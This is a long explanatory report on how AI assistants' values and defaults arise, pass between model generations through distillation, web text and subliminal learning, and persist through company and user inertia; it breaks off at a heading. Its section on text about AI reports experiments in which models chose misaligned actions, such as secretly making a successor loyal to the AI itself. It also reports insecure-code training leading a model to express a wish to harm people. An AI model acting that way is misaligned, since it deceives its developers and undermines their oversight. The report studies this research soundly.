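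All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese or telling a model that it was Chinese reduced this only slightly. In the second survey, the effect of a model's country of origin was about a tenth as large as the general lean towards American answers. Much of that lean came from a few subjects. Like the American participants, the models gave high ratings to statements about caring for others, were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex, and were less accepting of corporal punishment.

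The first survey was an imperfect test of nationality because the average Chinese answer was slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to those of individual Chinese people. The models' answers were also closer to the Americans', but by a much larger margin.

These results are consistent with distillation but do not show that it was the cause. Haslett and colleagues call their explanations speculative and note that distillation would not explain why the American teacher models had these values in the first place. About half of the text on the web is in English, which could affect models from both countries. Training for harmlessness could also raise a model's ratings for care, which Americans in the survey valued more than Chinese participants did. To separate these causes, researchers would need versions of the same Chinese model trained with and without a US model's answers.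 Haslett and colleagues could test only finished models, whose developers do not publish their training data.

Chinese models do differ from American ones on some questions that matter to the Chinese government. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), most models criticised the Chinese government's positions, but DeepSeek supported them in four cases. The French model Mistral supported them in two, including China's construction of artificial islands, so a model's country of origin does not fully explain its answers. Rewording the question also reversed Mistral's position in 11 cases.

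A model's political slant can also depend on the language it answers in. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025) found anti-American framing in some of DeepSeek-R1's answers in Chinese, but almost none in English. OpenAI's o3-mini showed none in either language. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found internal differences between models, identifying a feature for Chinese government control that was present in Qwen but not in Llama, and one for American exceptionalism that was present only in Llama. A network can represent an idea without endorsing it, so these features are weaker evidence about values than the answers are.

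A developer can apparently give its model its own positions on sensitive subjects while leaving its more ordinary moral leanings close to those of other developers' models. Probably few governments or companies would bother to change the career advice a model gives.

### The Artificial Hivemind debate

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that models from different companies resemble one another. The researchers gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They then used a program to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and calculated how similar pairs of answers were. Scores close to 1 mean that the answers are nearly the same.

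The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.81 with GPT-4o and 0.82 with a Qwen model. Some models also shared phrases. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the answers appeared to form two groups, a larger one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data or synthetic text may be the cause, but say the reason is unclear.

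Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores are hard to interpret without a better baseline. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but two answers to the same request share a subject and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. So they looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Half of these pairs scored above roughly 0.7, and between 20 and 32 per cent scored above 0.8, the level the researchers treat as a sign of convergence. The lowest average scores between different models are therefore about what two answers to the same request would score if they expressed different ideas.

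Some of the effect remained in this test, as the original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues claim that the published evidence does not establish the Hivemind, but they do not claim to have disproved it.

They also dispute that the metaphors fall into two groups, though their correction makes the answers look more concentrated on a single metaphor. In 750 new answers from 15 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models, 80.5 per cent compared time to a river, and the other comparisons were spread over many less common images. In a set of answers that the original researchers shared, 90.2 per cent used the river and only 3.3 per cent used weaving. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried, so answers about it exaggerate how alike the models are in general.

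The two groups also disagree about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues found that a method of choosing words more randomly left most of the similarity in place, and they called for changes to training. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. This helps users who ask for alternatives, but few people are likely to do so when they want advice on weighing a career against a partner.

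Neither team compared models with people. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) did in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, using 390 questions in 13 languages, each already answered by about three people. They collected nearly 450,000 answers from 23 open models. Answers from two different people had an average similarity of 0.66, compared with 0.75 for two different models and 0.86 for the same model asked twice. Switching models therefore added some variety, but less than asking another person would.

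Different models' answers were more alike than different people's in every language except Basque. The gap in variety between one model's answers and several people's tended to be larger in languages the model handled better. Some of the apparent variety came from very small models that wrote incoherent text outside English.

The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, and this could make them overlap more because longer answers can cover more of the same points. When Davey and colleagues compared repeated answers from one model, shortening the answers hardly changed the result. They did not report this check for comparisons between different models, so length could explain part of the greater overlap there.

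The three studies measured the similarity of texts, not of values. Two answers about the job offer that both discussed salary, distance and the relationship would probably score as very similar, even if one favoured moving and the other staying. Two assistants could also use different arguments and still put the career first. The Hivemind results make it more plausible that competing assistants raise the same considerations, but they provide little evidence about how much weight the assistants give each one.

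### Similar principles, different decisions

Direct tests of models' values show both agreement and disagreement. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave 66 models from five countries a questionnaire for Swiss voters. The models clustered tightly to the left of the average member of parliament, and neither a model's country nor whether it could be downloaded predicted its position. The leading models agreed with one another more than politicians from the same party did.

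Barmettler then had leading models vote yes or no on 48 real Swiss referendums. The eight that gave enough answers to analyse now agreed most with centrist parties, and their positions on the questionnaire did not predict how they voted. They also disagreed more visibly, with Grok voting yes only three times and Mistral eight times, while GPT-5.4 and Claude voted yes on about half. Grok and Mistral rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, which suggests an aversion to change. In the Waterloo experiment, by contrast, the preference for existing policies varied little between models.

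GPT-5.4 matched the actual result in 97.9 per cent of the referendums and Grok in 60.4 per cent. Some models may have memorised the results from their training text, though Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy for votes held after a model's release. The comparison shows that models that agree on a questionnaire can still make very different decisions.

The order of priorities varies too. In *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026), all eight models ranked universalism, meaning concern for everyone's welfare, and security among their top three values. Four put universalism first and the rest security. Even models from the same company differed, with Google's Gemma and Gemini on opposite sides. Grok was the most distinctive, because it ranked independence of thought and action second and ranked power higher than any other model did.

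*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found clearer differences between companies when requests forced models to trade one value off against another. Claude models more often stressed ethical responsibility, OpenAI models more often stressed efficiency and professional excellence, and Gemini and Grok more often stressed emotional depth. If these differences extend to personal advice, a second assistant might list the same considerations about the job offer but give the partner more than one paragraph.

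## How later models inherit values from AI-generated text

Companies soon replace their AI assistants with newer models, but text by and about the old models remains. Later models may learn from the answers a retired model gave, the pages people published with its help, and the articles others wrote about it.

### Three routes from one model to the next

Values pass most directly between models within a single company, when it trains its next model on the current one's successful answers or uses a large model to train a smaller one. Tang and Yen's experiment on attitudes to risk showed that even correct answers about science can transmit the priorities of the model that wrote them.

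The second route is the web. People publish text that an assistant wrote or edited, and developers later collect it with other web text as training data. A model can inherit a leaning this way from any company's assistant, and its developer may never know which one.

The third route is human writing about AI. Journalists, researchers and novelists describe how AI systems behave, and some of them name ChatGPT or Claude. A model that learns from these descriptions may pick up how an assistant is supposed to answer, even if it sees no AI-written text.

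Web text matters mainly in pretraining. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, expect it to have little effect on post-training, because developers mostly generate fresh data for that stage. But developers often use an existing model to generate that data, so the first route applies there.

### How much of the web AI has written

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24 per cent of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026 (95 per cent interval 22.9 to 24.4). The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

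They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the public web that many developers use for pretraining. Two programs then looked for signs of AI writing. One had learned from labelled examples, and the other, which they used only on pages containing English, judges how predictable a text is to a language model. Both programs make mistakes, so the researchers had to estimate how many. Almost any page from before 2022 that a detector flags is a false alarm, and collections of known AI text show how much a detector misses. The simplest correction is:

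true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of the correction, which allows error rates to differ between kinds of page. The narrow interval still depends on the correction's assumptions. In tests on languages other than English, the main detector found only 36 per cent of the AI text, so the estimate for those pages (17.0 per cent) depends heavily on the correction. The estimate for English-only pages is 32.8 per cent.

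These figures cover all pages, old and new. For new ones, Dolezal and colleagues took the earliest archived copies of English-language pages from August 2022 to May 2025 and ran the longest paragraph of each through a commercial detector. By the end of that period, about 35 per cent were AI-generated or AI-assisted. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) also found 35 per cent, for pages in a July 2026 snapshot that carried a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Only 10 to 15 per cent of pages have such a date, and they are not a random selection. About a third is a reasonable estimate for new English-language pages, though the true share may be higher by now.

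The estimates for all English-language pages are much further apart. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI writing on only 10 per cent, although they used the same archive and the same main detector as Visokay and colleagues. AI text that the detector missed explains little of the gap, because the formula raises 10 per cent only to about 13, given a detection rate of about 73 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The rest probably comes from what each team counted. Visokay and colleagues seem to have set the detector to flag pages more readily, since it wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of older English-only pages. They also removed menus and excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text.

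The share of AI text on the web is weak evidence of which values a later model might inherit. Nearly four-fifths of the increase came from sites that few others link to, such as those of roofing contractors, hair salons and dog-walking services. A model can learn little from such pages about how to weigh a career against a partner. The archive also leaves out much of social media, where people do discuss such choices, and detectors don't work reliably on short posts. Developers filter and reweight the text they collect, so even an exact figure for the web would not give the share in any model's training data.

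Dolezal and colleagues did find two differences in content. AI-written sites were 33 per cent more similar to one another in meaning than other sites, though both similarity scores were very low (0.070 and 0.053). They also scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. In months with more AI text, the whole sample was more similar and more positive, but two things that rise over the same three years can correlate without one causing the other. The researchers found no significant link between AI text and uniformity of style or factual errors. Of these results, the positive tone is perhaps the closest to a value. A model that learned from thousands of cheerful pages about new beginnings might describe the move to another city more warmly than the evidence supports.

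### What models learn from text about AI

The best test of the third route is *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026), which trained language models from scratch that differed only in how much text about AI they learned from and what that text described. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and learned from about 550 billion tokens (word fragments).

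To measure the result, the researchers wrote 4,174 scenarios with the help of Claude Opus 4.5. Each gave an AI two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning it served the AI's own power or survival against its developers' wishes. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can either make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values.

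A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 9 per cent in a version for which about 1 per cent of the training text was AI-written articles, stories and papers about AIs that behaved well in similar situations. Adding the same amount of text about AIs that behaved badly raised the rate to 51 per cent, while removing most discussion of AI instead lowered it to 31 per cent.

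These results come from scenarios that the added documents covered, with about 2,800 documents for each. The researchers also tested the model on 1,503 scenarios that no document covered. On those, the text about good behaviour still reduced misaligned choices from 40 to 6 per cent, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. The text about bad behaviour made no difference on those scenarios.

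All the models then went through the same post-training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. The gap had shrunk from 36 percentage points to 25.

After post-training, the model trained on extra text about bad behaviour was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text, a result that doesn't fit a simple account of inheritance. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. If that is right, a leaning that people have described and criticised at length might be easier to remove than one nobody has noticed.

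The experiment's scenarios were about power and deception, and it used far more text about each one than the web is likely to contain about how assistants give career advice. Still, it shows that descriptions of AI can change how a model behaves. Research on defaults could therefore reinforce them, since a published finding that assistants put growth before connection could help teach later models that this is what assistants do.

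### Why a narrow leaning might spread

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic propose a reason why training on one subject can change a model's behaviour on others. To predict text well, a model has to learn to continue it as many different people and characters would, such as a jealous colleague, a president or a robot in a film. According to the researchers, post-training keeps this ability but selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and users mostly get answers in that character.

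On this view, every training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Suppose a model starts out treating the Assistant as equally likely to be a career coach or an old friend. It is then trained on an answer with four paragraphs about the job and one about the partner. If a career coach would be three times as likely as an old friend to write that answer, the odds become three to one in favour of the coach. The Assistant's answers to other questions, perhaps including one about caring for a parent, should then shift too.

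The theory makes sense of some strange results. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code without saying why, it also began to express a wish to harm people. The theory's explanation is that someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in other ways. The effect disappeared when the training prompts asked for insecure code, because complying with a request is not a sign of malice.

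In another experiment that bears directly on the third route, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Fiction may have a similar effect. When given an unfinished thought about hiding its "secret goal", Claude Opus 4 wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues think post-training is very unlikely to have taught the model this.

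There is also evidence inside the models, which use many of the same features for the Assistant as for human characters. Artificially strengthening a feature for sarcasm or flattery makes the Assistant more sarcastic or flattering.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains. It is also easier to explain behaviour with the theory than to predict it, because the same answer can suggest several characters. For example, a long section on salary might come from a career coach, or from a friend who knows the person is in debt. But if the theory is broadly right, each generation of assistants gives later models more examples of what an assistant is like, and developers may find it harder to create one with a different character.

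### Subliminal learning

In the cases so far, a person could in principle find the leaning in the training text. That is not possible in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025. The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and separators.
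3. They train a student, usually a copy of the same original model, on about 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, in many different wordings. It names cats more often than it did before.

Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument for why this could happen when the two models start from the same network. Learning to imitate any of the teacher's output moves the student's parameters roughly toward the teacher's, which can also give the student the preference for cats. Subliminal learning did not occur when they tried it with models that had started from different networks. If that were always true, a company's model could pass traits to its successor this way only when both came from the same base model.

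Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on a common shortcut in training. Instead of adjusting every number in a network, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each original table of numbers, W₀, as it is and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

B and A are two narrow tables, the rank r sets how narrow they are, and α controls the size of the correction. For a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, a rank of 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

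The effect on Qwen models was strongest at intermediate ranks and weak at very low or very high ones. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at all. Training the whole network eliminated the effect.

Subliminal learning also depended heavily on the system prompt. Before training, the Qwen model named wolves 8.9 per cent of the time. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it named them up to 50.4 per cent of the time when given the same system prompt as during training. With no system prompt, the figure never rose above about 13 per cent. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on behaviour reliably.

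*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, published four months later, contradicts part of this. It reports transfer in Pythia-160M, a small model, when the researchers trained the whole network without LoRA. It also reports transfer between models that had different random starting weights, learned from different text, or had different designs.

Most of these effects were much weaker. The researchers counted the students that ended up with a stronger preference than every student of an unbiased teacher, and measured how much the probability of naming the animal had risen among them:

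| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Typical rise among those students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting numbers, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting numbers and order of text | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

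The last column leaves out every student that didn't beat the controls, so it overstates the average effect. The strongest results between different Pythia models tended to come after long training that made the students somewhat worse at predicting text.

Transfer was more consistent when the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next word fragment. With this method, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and pairs built on the same model had no consistent advantage. Competitors seldom have access to those probabilities, but a company has them for all its earlier models, so this method may matter more for its own later models than for competitors' models.

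The two papers show that LoRA is not necessary for subliminal learning, but that small changes in training can make the effect disappear. The Qwen models in the first paper had already been through post-training and the Pythia models in the second had not, so both papers' results on training a whole network may be right. Both papers deal mostly with favourite animals, with a few trees, colours and bands, and most of the detailed work in the second used a very small model. Neither paper shows that an assistant's priorities in career advice could pass through lists of numbers.

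The second paper also helps explain the effect. The researchers replaced the teacher's lists with random ones that matched them only in how often each number came first. In Pythia, this preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer. The teacher's preference had slightly changed which numbers it favoured, and the student learned from that. In OLMo, the random lists preserved only 5 to 36 per cent, so the order of the numbers or their fit with the prompt must have mattered more there.

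A student model may inherit a somewhat different preference from the one its teacher had. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers a favourite colour, city or animal and measured how the student's preference for 30 alternatives changed. In 75 per cent of cases, another answer, often a closely related one, gained more than the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could make its student favour green. The students trained on solutions to school mathematics problems and computer code as well as numbers, which brings the experiment closer to the reasoning that developers reuse. However, all the students started from the same model as their teacher and used LoRA. If values transfer similarly, a developer that tests a successor only for its predecessor's exact leaning on job offers could miss a broader shift towards ambition.

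### Replacing human text and adding to it

Several generations of models may learn from one another's output. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues described the worst outcome, which they called model collapse. When each model learns only from text by the previous one, rare words, facts and opinions disappear first, and eventually the text becomes useless.

Rare answers disappear partly by chance. If one answer in a thousand recommends staying for the partner, a sample of a thousand answers has a 37 per cent chance of including none that do. When that happens, the next model has no examples of that recommendation to learn from, and neither do its successors.

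Those experiments replaced the human text with AI text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues later found that keeping the original text and adding the AI text to it could prevent collapse. This is closer to what happens on the web. The rare answer then stays in the training data, although its share shrinks.

Keeping human text protects variety better than it protects balance. Suppose that human writing about job offers is evenly balanced, and that each model leans towards careers by an amount d more than the text it learned from. If every generation replaces the training text with its own, the leaning in that text reaches 10d after ten generations. If each generation instead adds a batch as large as the original human one, the leaning after ten generations is:

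d · (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/11) ≈ 2d

That is much slower, but it is still growing. It stops growing if people keep writing too. When a fraction h of each generation's training text is new human writing and the rest comes from the previous model, the leaning in the text settles at:

d · (1 − h) / h

If AI writes a third of the text, roughly its current share of new English-language web pages, the result is half of d. If it writes 90 per cent, the result is nine times d. So at present, AI-written text on the web probably adds little to a leaning that a model would have anyway. This assumes that d stays the same and that assistants don't influence what people write. The evidence on shared writing style makes the second assumption doubtful.

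Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether a real bias grows in this way. They trained a very small Qwen model on 27,752 human-written biographies, divided equally among 28 professions, and then had it write new ones for the next round of training. Each round's biographies replaced those from the previous round.

For each profession, the researchers measured the gap between how well the model recognised it from men's biographies and from women's. They squared these gaps and averaged them into one score. The score was 10.3 for the original model, 13.2 after training on the human biographies, and 19.4 after five rounds in which the model completed the openings of human-written biographies. The gaps mostly grew in the direction of existing stereotypes. The model became relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors.

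This bias began to grow before the model's general ability fell. After one round, the bias score had risen to 15.8, while the model's result on a broad knowledge test had hardly changed, from 42.1 to 42.0 per cent. A developer that checked only general ability would have missed the growing bias. By the fifth round, the test result had dropped to 32.1 per cent.

The pattern was less clear when the model wrote whole biographies from three examples. The bias score rose to 18.8 in the second round but was back to 13.5 by the fifth. By then the model scored 24.6 per cent on the knowledge test, about the same as guessing, so the bias may have shrunk only because the model could no longer do the task well. The text alone was apparently enough to carry the bias. When the researchers restarted from the original model in every round and passed on only the text, the bias score still reached 17.9 with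 one writing method and 18.9 with the other.

A model with half a billion parameters, trained only on biographies it generated, is very different from a commercial assistant. The result still supports one part of the argument for entrenchment, that repeated training can strengthen an existing leaning and not only pull outputs towards an average.

### Filtering, provenance and retraining

A developer could try to keep AI-written text out of pretraining. Suppose 32.8 per cent of English-language pages contain AI text, and the developer filters them with the main detector that Visokay and colleagues used. If the detector catches about 73 per cent of those pages and wrongly removes 4.5 per cent of the others, about 12 per cent of the remaining pages would still contain AI text. The filter could also wrongly remove many bilingual pages, because the same detector raised false alarms on 28.5 per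 cent of older ones. Commercial detectors can do much better, and one flagged only two of 20,100 pages from before 2022.

Tice and colleagues filtered their pretraining text by subject, using a list of terms to remove discussion of AI. The list flagged 9.3 per cent of the text, but filtering improved the model's behaviour much less than adding good examples did. Removing every mention of a trait also doesn't stop subliminal learning, because the number lists that pass on the trait never mention it.

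Dolezal and colleagues recommend recording provenance, meaning where a text came from, instead of trying to detect AI writing afterwards. Authors could attach a cryptographic signature to show that a person wrote the text. A company can track the provenance of its own models' answers mostly by keeping good records. A developer that knew which model wrote each training example could leave out the output of a model whose priorities it had come to regret. However, a signature can't show where an author's opinions came from. Someone who had absorbed an assistant's emphasis could honestly sign an essay that repeats it.

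The alternative is to let the model inherit the leaning and then train it away. Tice and colleagues used post-training that included more than two million conversations and 270,000 preferences, but models with different pretraining still differed by 25 points. This was not a fair test of post-training, because the safety examples mainly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, while the scenarios were about deception and power. Phan and colleagues trained directly against uneven political answers and made a large difference with about 500 prompts for each goal.

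Developers may not have to repeat all of pretraining to change what a model learned from it. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the good examples only in the last tenth of pretraining. This lowered average performance on seven tests of ability by at most four percentage points. A company that knows which leaning it wants to change can therefore do so with a fairly small loss in performance, at least in a model of this size.

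It is harder to make the change hold in situations the training did not cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, 2026) examined this using older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. Training it to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas worked better, and cut its misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behaved well also helped.

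In December 2026, Jack Lindsey, one of the three researchers behind the persona selection model, wrote in an update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He said that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is in tension with the persona selection theory, which treats every training example as evidence about the assistant's whole character, though the theory allows for some examples being weak evidence. An assistant that learns to give the partner as much space as the salary in answers about job offers may have learned only how to format those answers. It could still put the career first when someone asks whether to work fewer hours to look after a parent.

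## Why developers keep a default or change it

A developer that finds a leaning in its assistant and knows how to train it away may still leave it alone. Retraining takes work, customers may complain, and some of the staff probably like the assistant as it is. In addition to what models inherit through training data, Forethought's essay on stickiness describes three human sources of inertia: the company's own institutions, the habits of users and outside developers, and public expectations.

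### Inertia inside the company

A proposal to change an AI assistant's defaults, for example so that advice about job offers gives relationships as much room as careers, can face resistance within the company for several reasons. Legal, policy and research staff may all have helped to agree the current specification, and reopening it would take up their time. The company may have built its training methods around this kind of specification. It has also watched the current behaviour across billions of conversations and knows most of the ways it goes wrong, whereas a large change could fail in ways nobody has seen. The people who wrote the specification are also attached to it. Forethought expects these pressures to produce small, cautious revisions rather than a fresh look at what would be best.

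OpenAI's account of how it revises the Model Spec partly supports this. Anyone at the company can propose a change, but dozens of people have contributed text and a broad group from different departments approves the final version, so whoever proposes a change has many people to persuade. But OpenAI also lists revisability among its three criteria for a successful specification, and it reports that staff often reach real agreement once they write down the trade-offs precisely. The failed proposals would be more revealing, but OpenAI doesn't publish them.

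Institutional inertia mostly preserves behaviour that a company has written down or tests for. Neither company's specification covers how much space an answer gives the partner, so no committee has to approve a change to it. Retraining for another purpose could shift the emphasis in either direction without anyone objecting, or the emphasis could last for years because nobody thinks to check it.

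Forethought worries most about a period of very rapid progress, in which AI systems do the research and each generation replaces the last within weeks. Staff making urgent decisions might carry the old specification over to far more capable models without really deciding to. AI could help them rewrite it, but they might not trust that help if they suspected the AI of working against them. Researchers disagree about whether progress will be that fast.

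### Users and the software built on a model

People get used to how an assistant behaves and dislike changes, much as they dislike a redesigned app. Developers risk criticism whether they make an assistant refuse more or less, since some users see more refusals as overreach and others see fewer as irresponsible.

Software may be harder to change than habits. A homework website built on a company's model may rely on that model to refuse requests for dangerous instructions. If the model stopped refusing, the site's owner would have to add a separate filter. Forethought compares such expectations to JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. Its designers did little to plan for the future, but so much software now depends on it that changing it would be very hard.

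A developer can ease the problem by keeping old versions available. OpenAI offers businesses fixed versions of its models and one that tracks ChatGPT and changes regularly. OpenAI's *Changelog* advises customers to build products on its GPT-6.2 models and use the changing version for testing. Companies and universities that use ChatGPT can also turn on some older models for a limited period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. This lets OpenAI change the default for most people while giving organisations that depend on the old one more time to switch.

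Forethought points out that this inertia applies only to existing uses, and the most important uses of AI may not have begun. The inertia also varies with the behaviour. For example, few programs would break if an assistant wrote a second paragraph about the partner.

### The GPT-4o protests

Forethought cites GPT-4o as a model that OpenAI found hard to drop because of its mannerisms. The record is more mixed than that.

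GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests began within hours under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI let some users choose GPT-4o again, but it kept GPT-5 as the default. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of users' claims that the newer models were colder, describes GPT-4o as restored as the default for paying users. But *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes it as an optional older model, and Wu's count ends when GPT-5 took over.

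OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether on 13 February 2026, after giving about two weeks' notice and despite renewed protests from users. The first protests had delayed the retirement by about six months.

OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) estimated this at about 100,000 people, assuming that ChatGPT had 100 million daily users. Only paying subscribers could select a model (Thurrott, *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February*, 2026), so the percentage probably understates how many people wanted GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who could choose.

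The protesters were a small part of ChatGPT's users. Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days, which came from only 381 accounts. About 27 per cent of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13 per cent described relying on it for work. Some users objected mainly to losing the choice. One wrote that being able to pick whom to talk to was "a basic right that you took away". Wu gathered 61,846 posts over eight months, but searched for the protesters' hashtag, so the collection can't show how many people were content with the change.

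OpenAI says that feedback from the protests directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which came with settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Some supporters are still campaigning for GPT-4o. In October 2026 one of them proposed that OpenAI release the retired model's weights, the numbers that make up the network, for anyone to keep, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reports in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). Businesses can use versions of GPT-4o until 14 January 2027, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) warns that some website plugins may still depend on its smaller relative, GPT-4o mini. There was a smaller protest when OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026. Fans complained that its replacement was worse, Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*.

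Users were defending things they could notice, such as warmth and creativity. Even these are not very fixed. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record at least five changes to the tone or style of ChatGPT's everyday models between January and May 2026. In February, OpenAI changed GPT-5.2 so that its answers to people seeking advice would more reliably put the most important information first. In an answer about a job offer, it matters a great deal whether the salary or the effect on the user's partner counts as most important. Users who would protest at a colder tone may never notice a change in what comes first.

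### The case that competition will undo early choices

If companies adjust their assistants this often, today's defaults may not last. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) consider this the main objection to their view that the character of AI systems will have a large effect on the future. They define character as an AI's stable dispositions, including any that come from a system prompt.

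The first part of the objection is that competition will decide which characters survive. Companies need profits, satisfied users and public approval, and governments want military power. These pressures might push every company towards the same very helpful and perhaps flattering assistant, or lead companies to let each user choose a character. In either case, what a developer preferred in 2026 would soon stop mattering.

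The second part is that people will tell AI systems what to do. An AI's character makes little difference to a task with a checkable answer, and determined users can rewrite the system prompt, retrain an open model or split a forbidden task into harmless pieces. MacAskill and Davidson give the example of a company deciding how much computing power to devote to safety research. An AI adviser might influence the decision slightly, but market forces and the leaders' priorities would matter far more.

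OpenAI (2025) similarly relies on competition. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, it gives outside businesses broad freedom to restrict their own products, trusting that those which restrict users too much will lose out in an open market. Competition may correct excessive restrictions, because users notice refusals. It is less likely to correct misplaced emphasis, because a customer is unlikely to leave an assistant for undervaluing relationships if its answers seem sensible.

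### What competition leaves open

MacAskill and Davidson accept that these pressures narrow the options considerably, but argue that developers still have a lot of choice. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok differ in character and all have users. If progress speeds up, there may be only a few leading companies, or one, and too little time for the market to eliminate small differences. People also often ask for help without a settled goal. For example, someone unsure how to vote might be happy with many kinds of answer.

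This is convincing about advice. The leading models voted very differently on Swiss referendums, which suggests that the market has not forced them to make the same judgments. But a company that is free to choose its default is also free to change it later, so the reply does not show that an early choice will last.

They also argue that some changes would do a lot of good at almost no cost to the company. Constitutional crises are too rare for the market to determine how an AI behaves in one, and a user who is mildly annoyed when an assistant encourages them to reflect on their values probably won't switch to another. Giving the partner more space looks like one of these changes. In Castro and colleagues' mathematical model, a small bias in the default hardly affected users' average satisfaction, so removing one should hardly affect it either.

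The change is easy to make, which weakens both the competition argument and the case for entrenchment. If a company could easily correct a default and hasn't, the default is neglected rather than entrenched. Market indifference can explain why a leaning goes uncorrected for years, but not why a company that wanted to correct it would fail.

The reply that matters most for entrenchment concerns public expectations, which MacAskill and Davidson think could depend on which assistants people meet first. If people first meet assistants with ethical commitments, they may be horrified by one that helps with something unethical. If they first meet assistants that act as pure tools, they may find it natural for an AI to help with anything legal and resent one that objects. Companies would build what people expected, which would reinforce the expectation. Regulation, companies' existing data and their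 staff's habits could add to the effect.

The first assistants people use could well shape what they expect for years, but the evidence so far is thin. MacAskill and Davidson mention past swings in attitudes to nuclear power, the pesticide DDT and facial recognition. Those swings support the claim that opinion about a technology is malleable, but they also show that expectations can change after they form. Better evidence would come from similar countries where people first used different kinds of assistant and still expected different things years later. People also have to notice a behaviour to form expectations about it, which is much easier with refusals than with the relative length of two paragraphs.

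### What the companies rewrote

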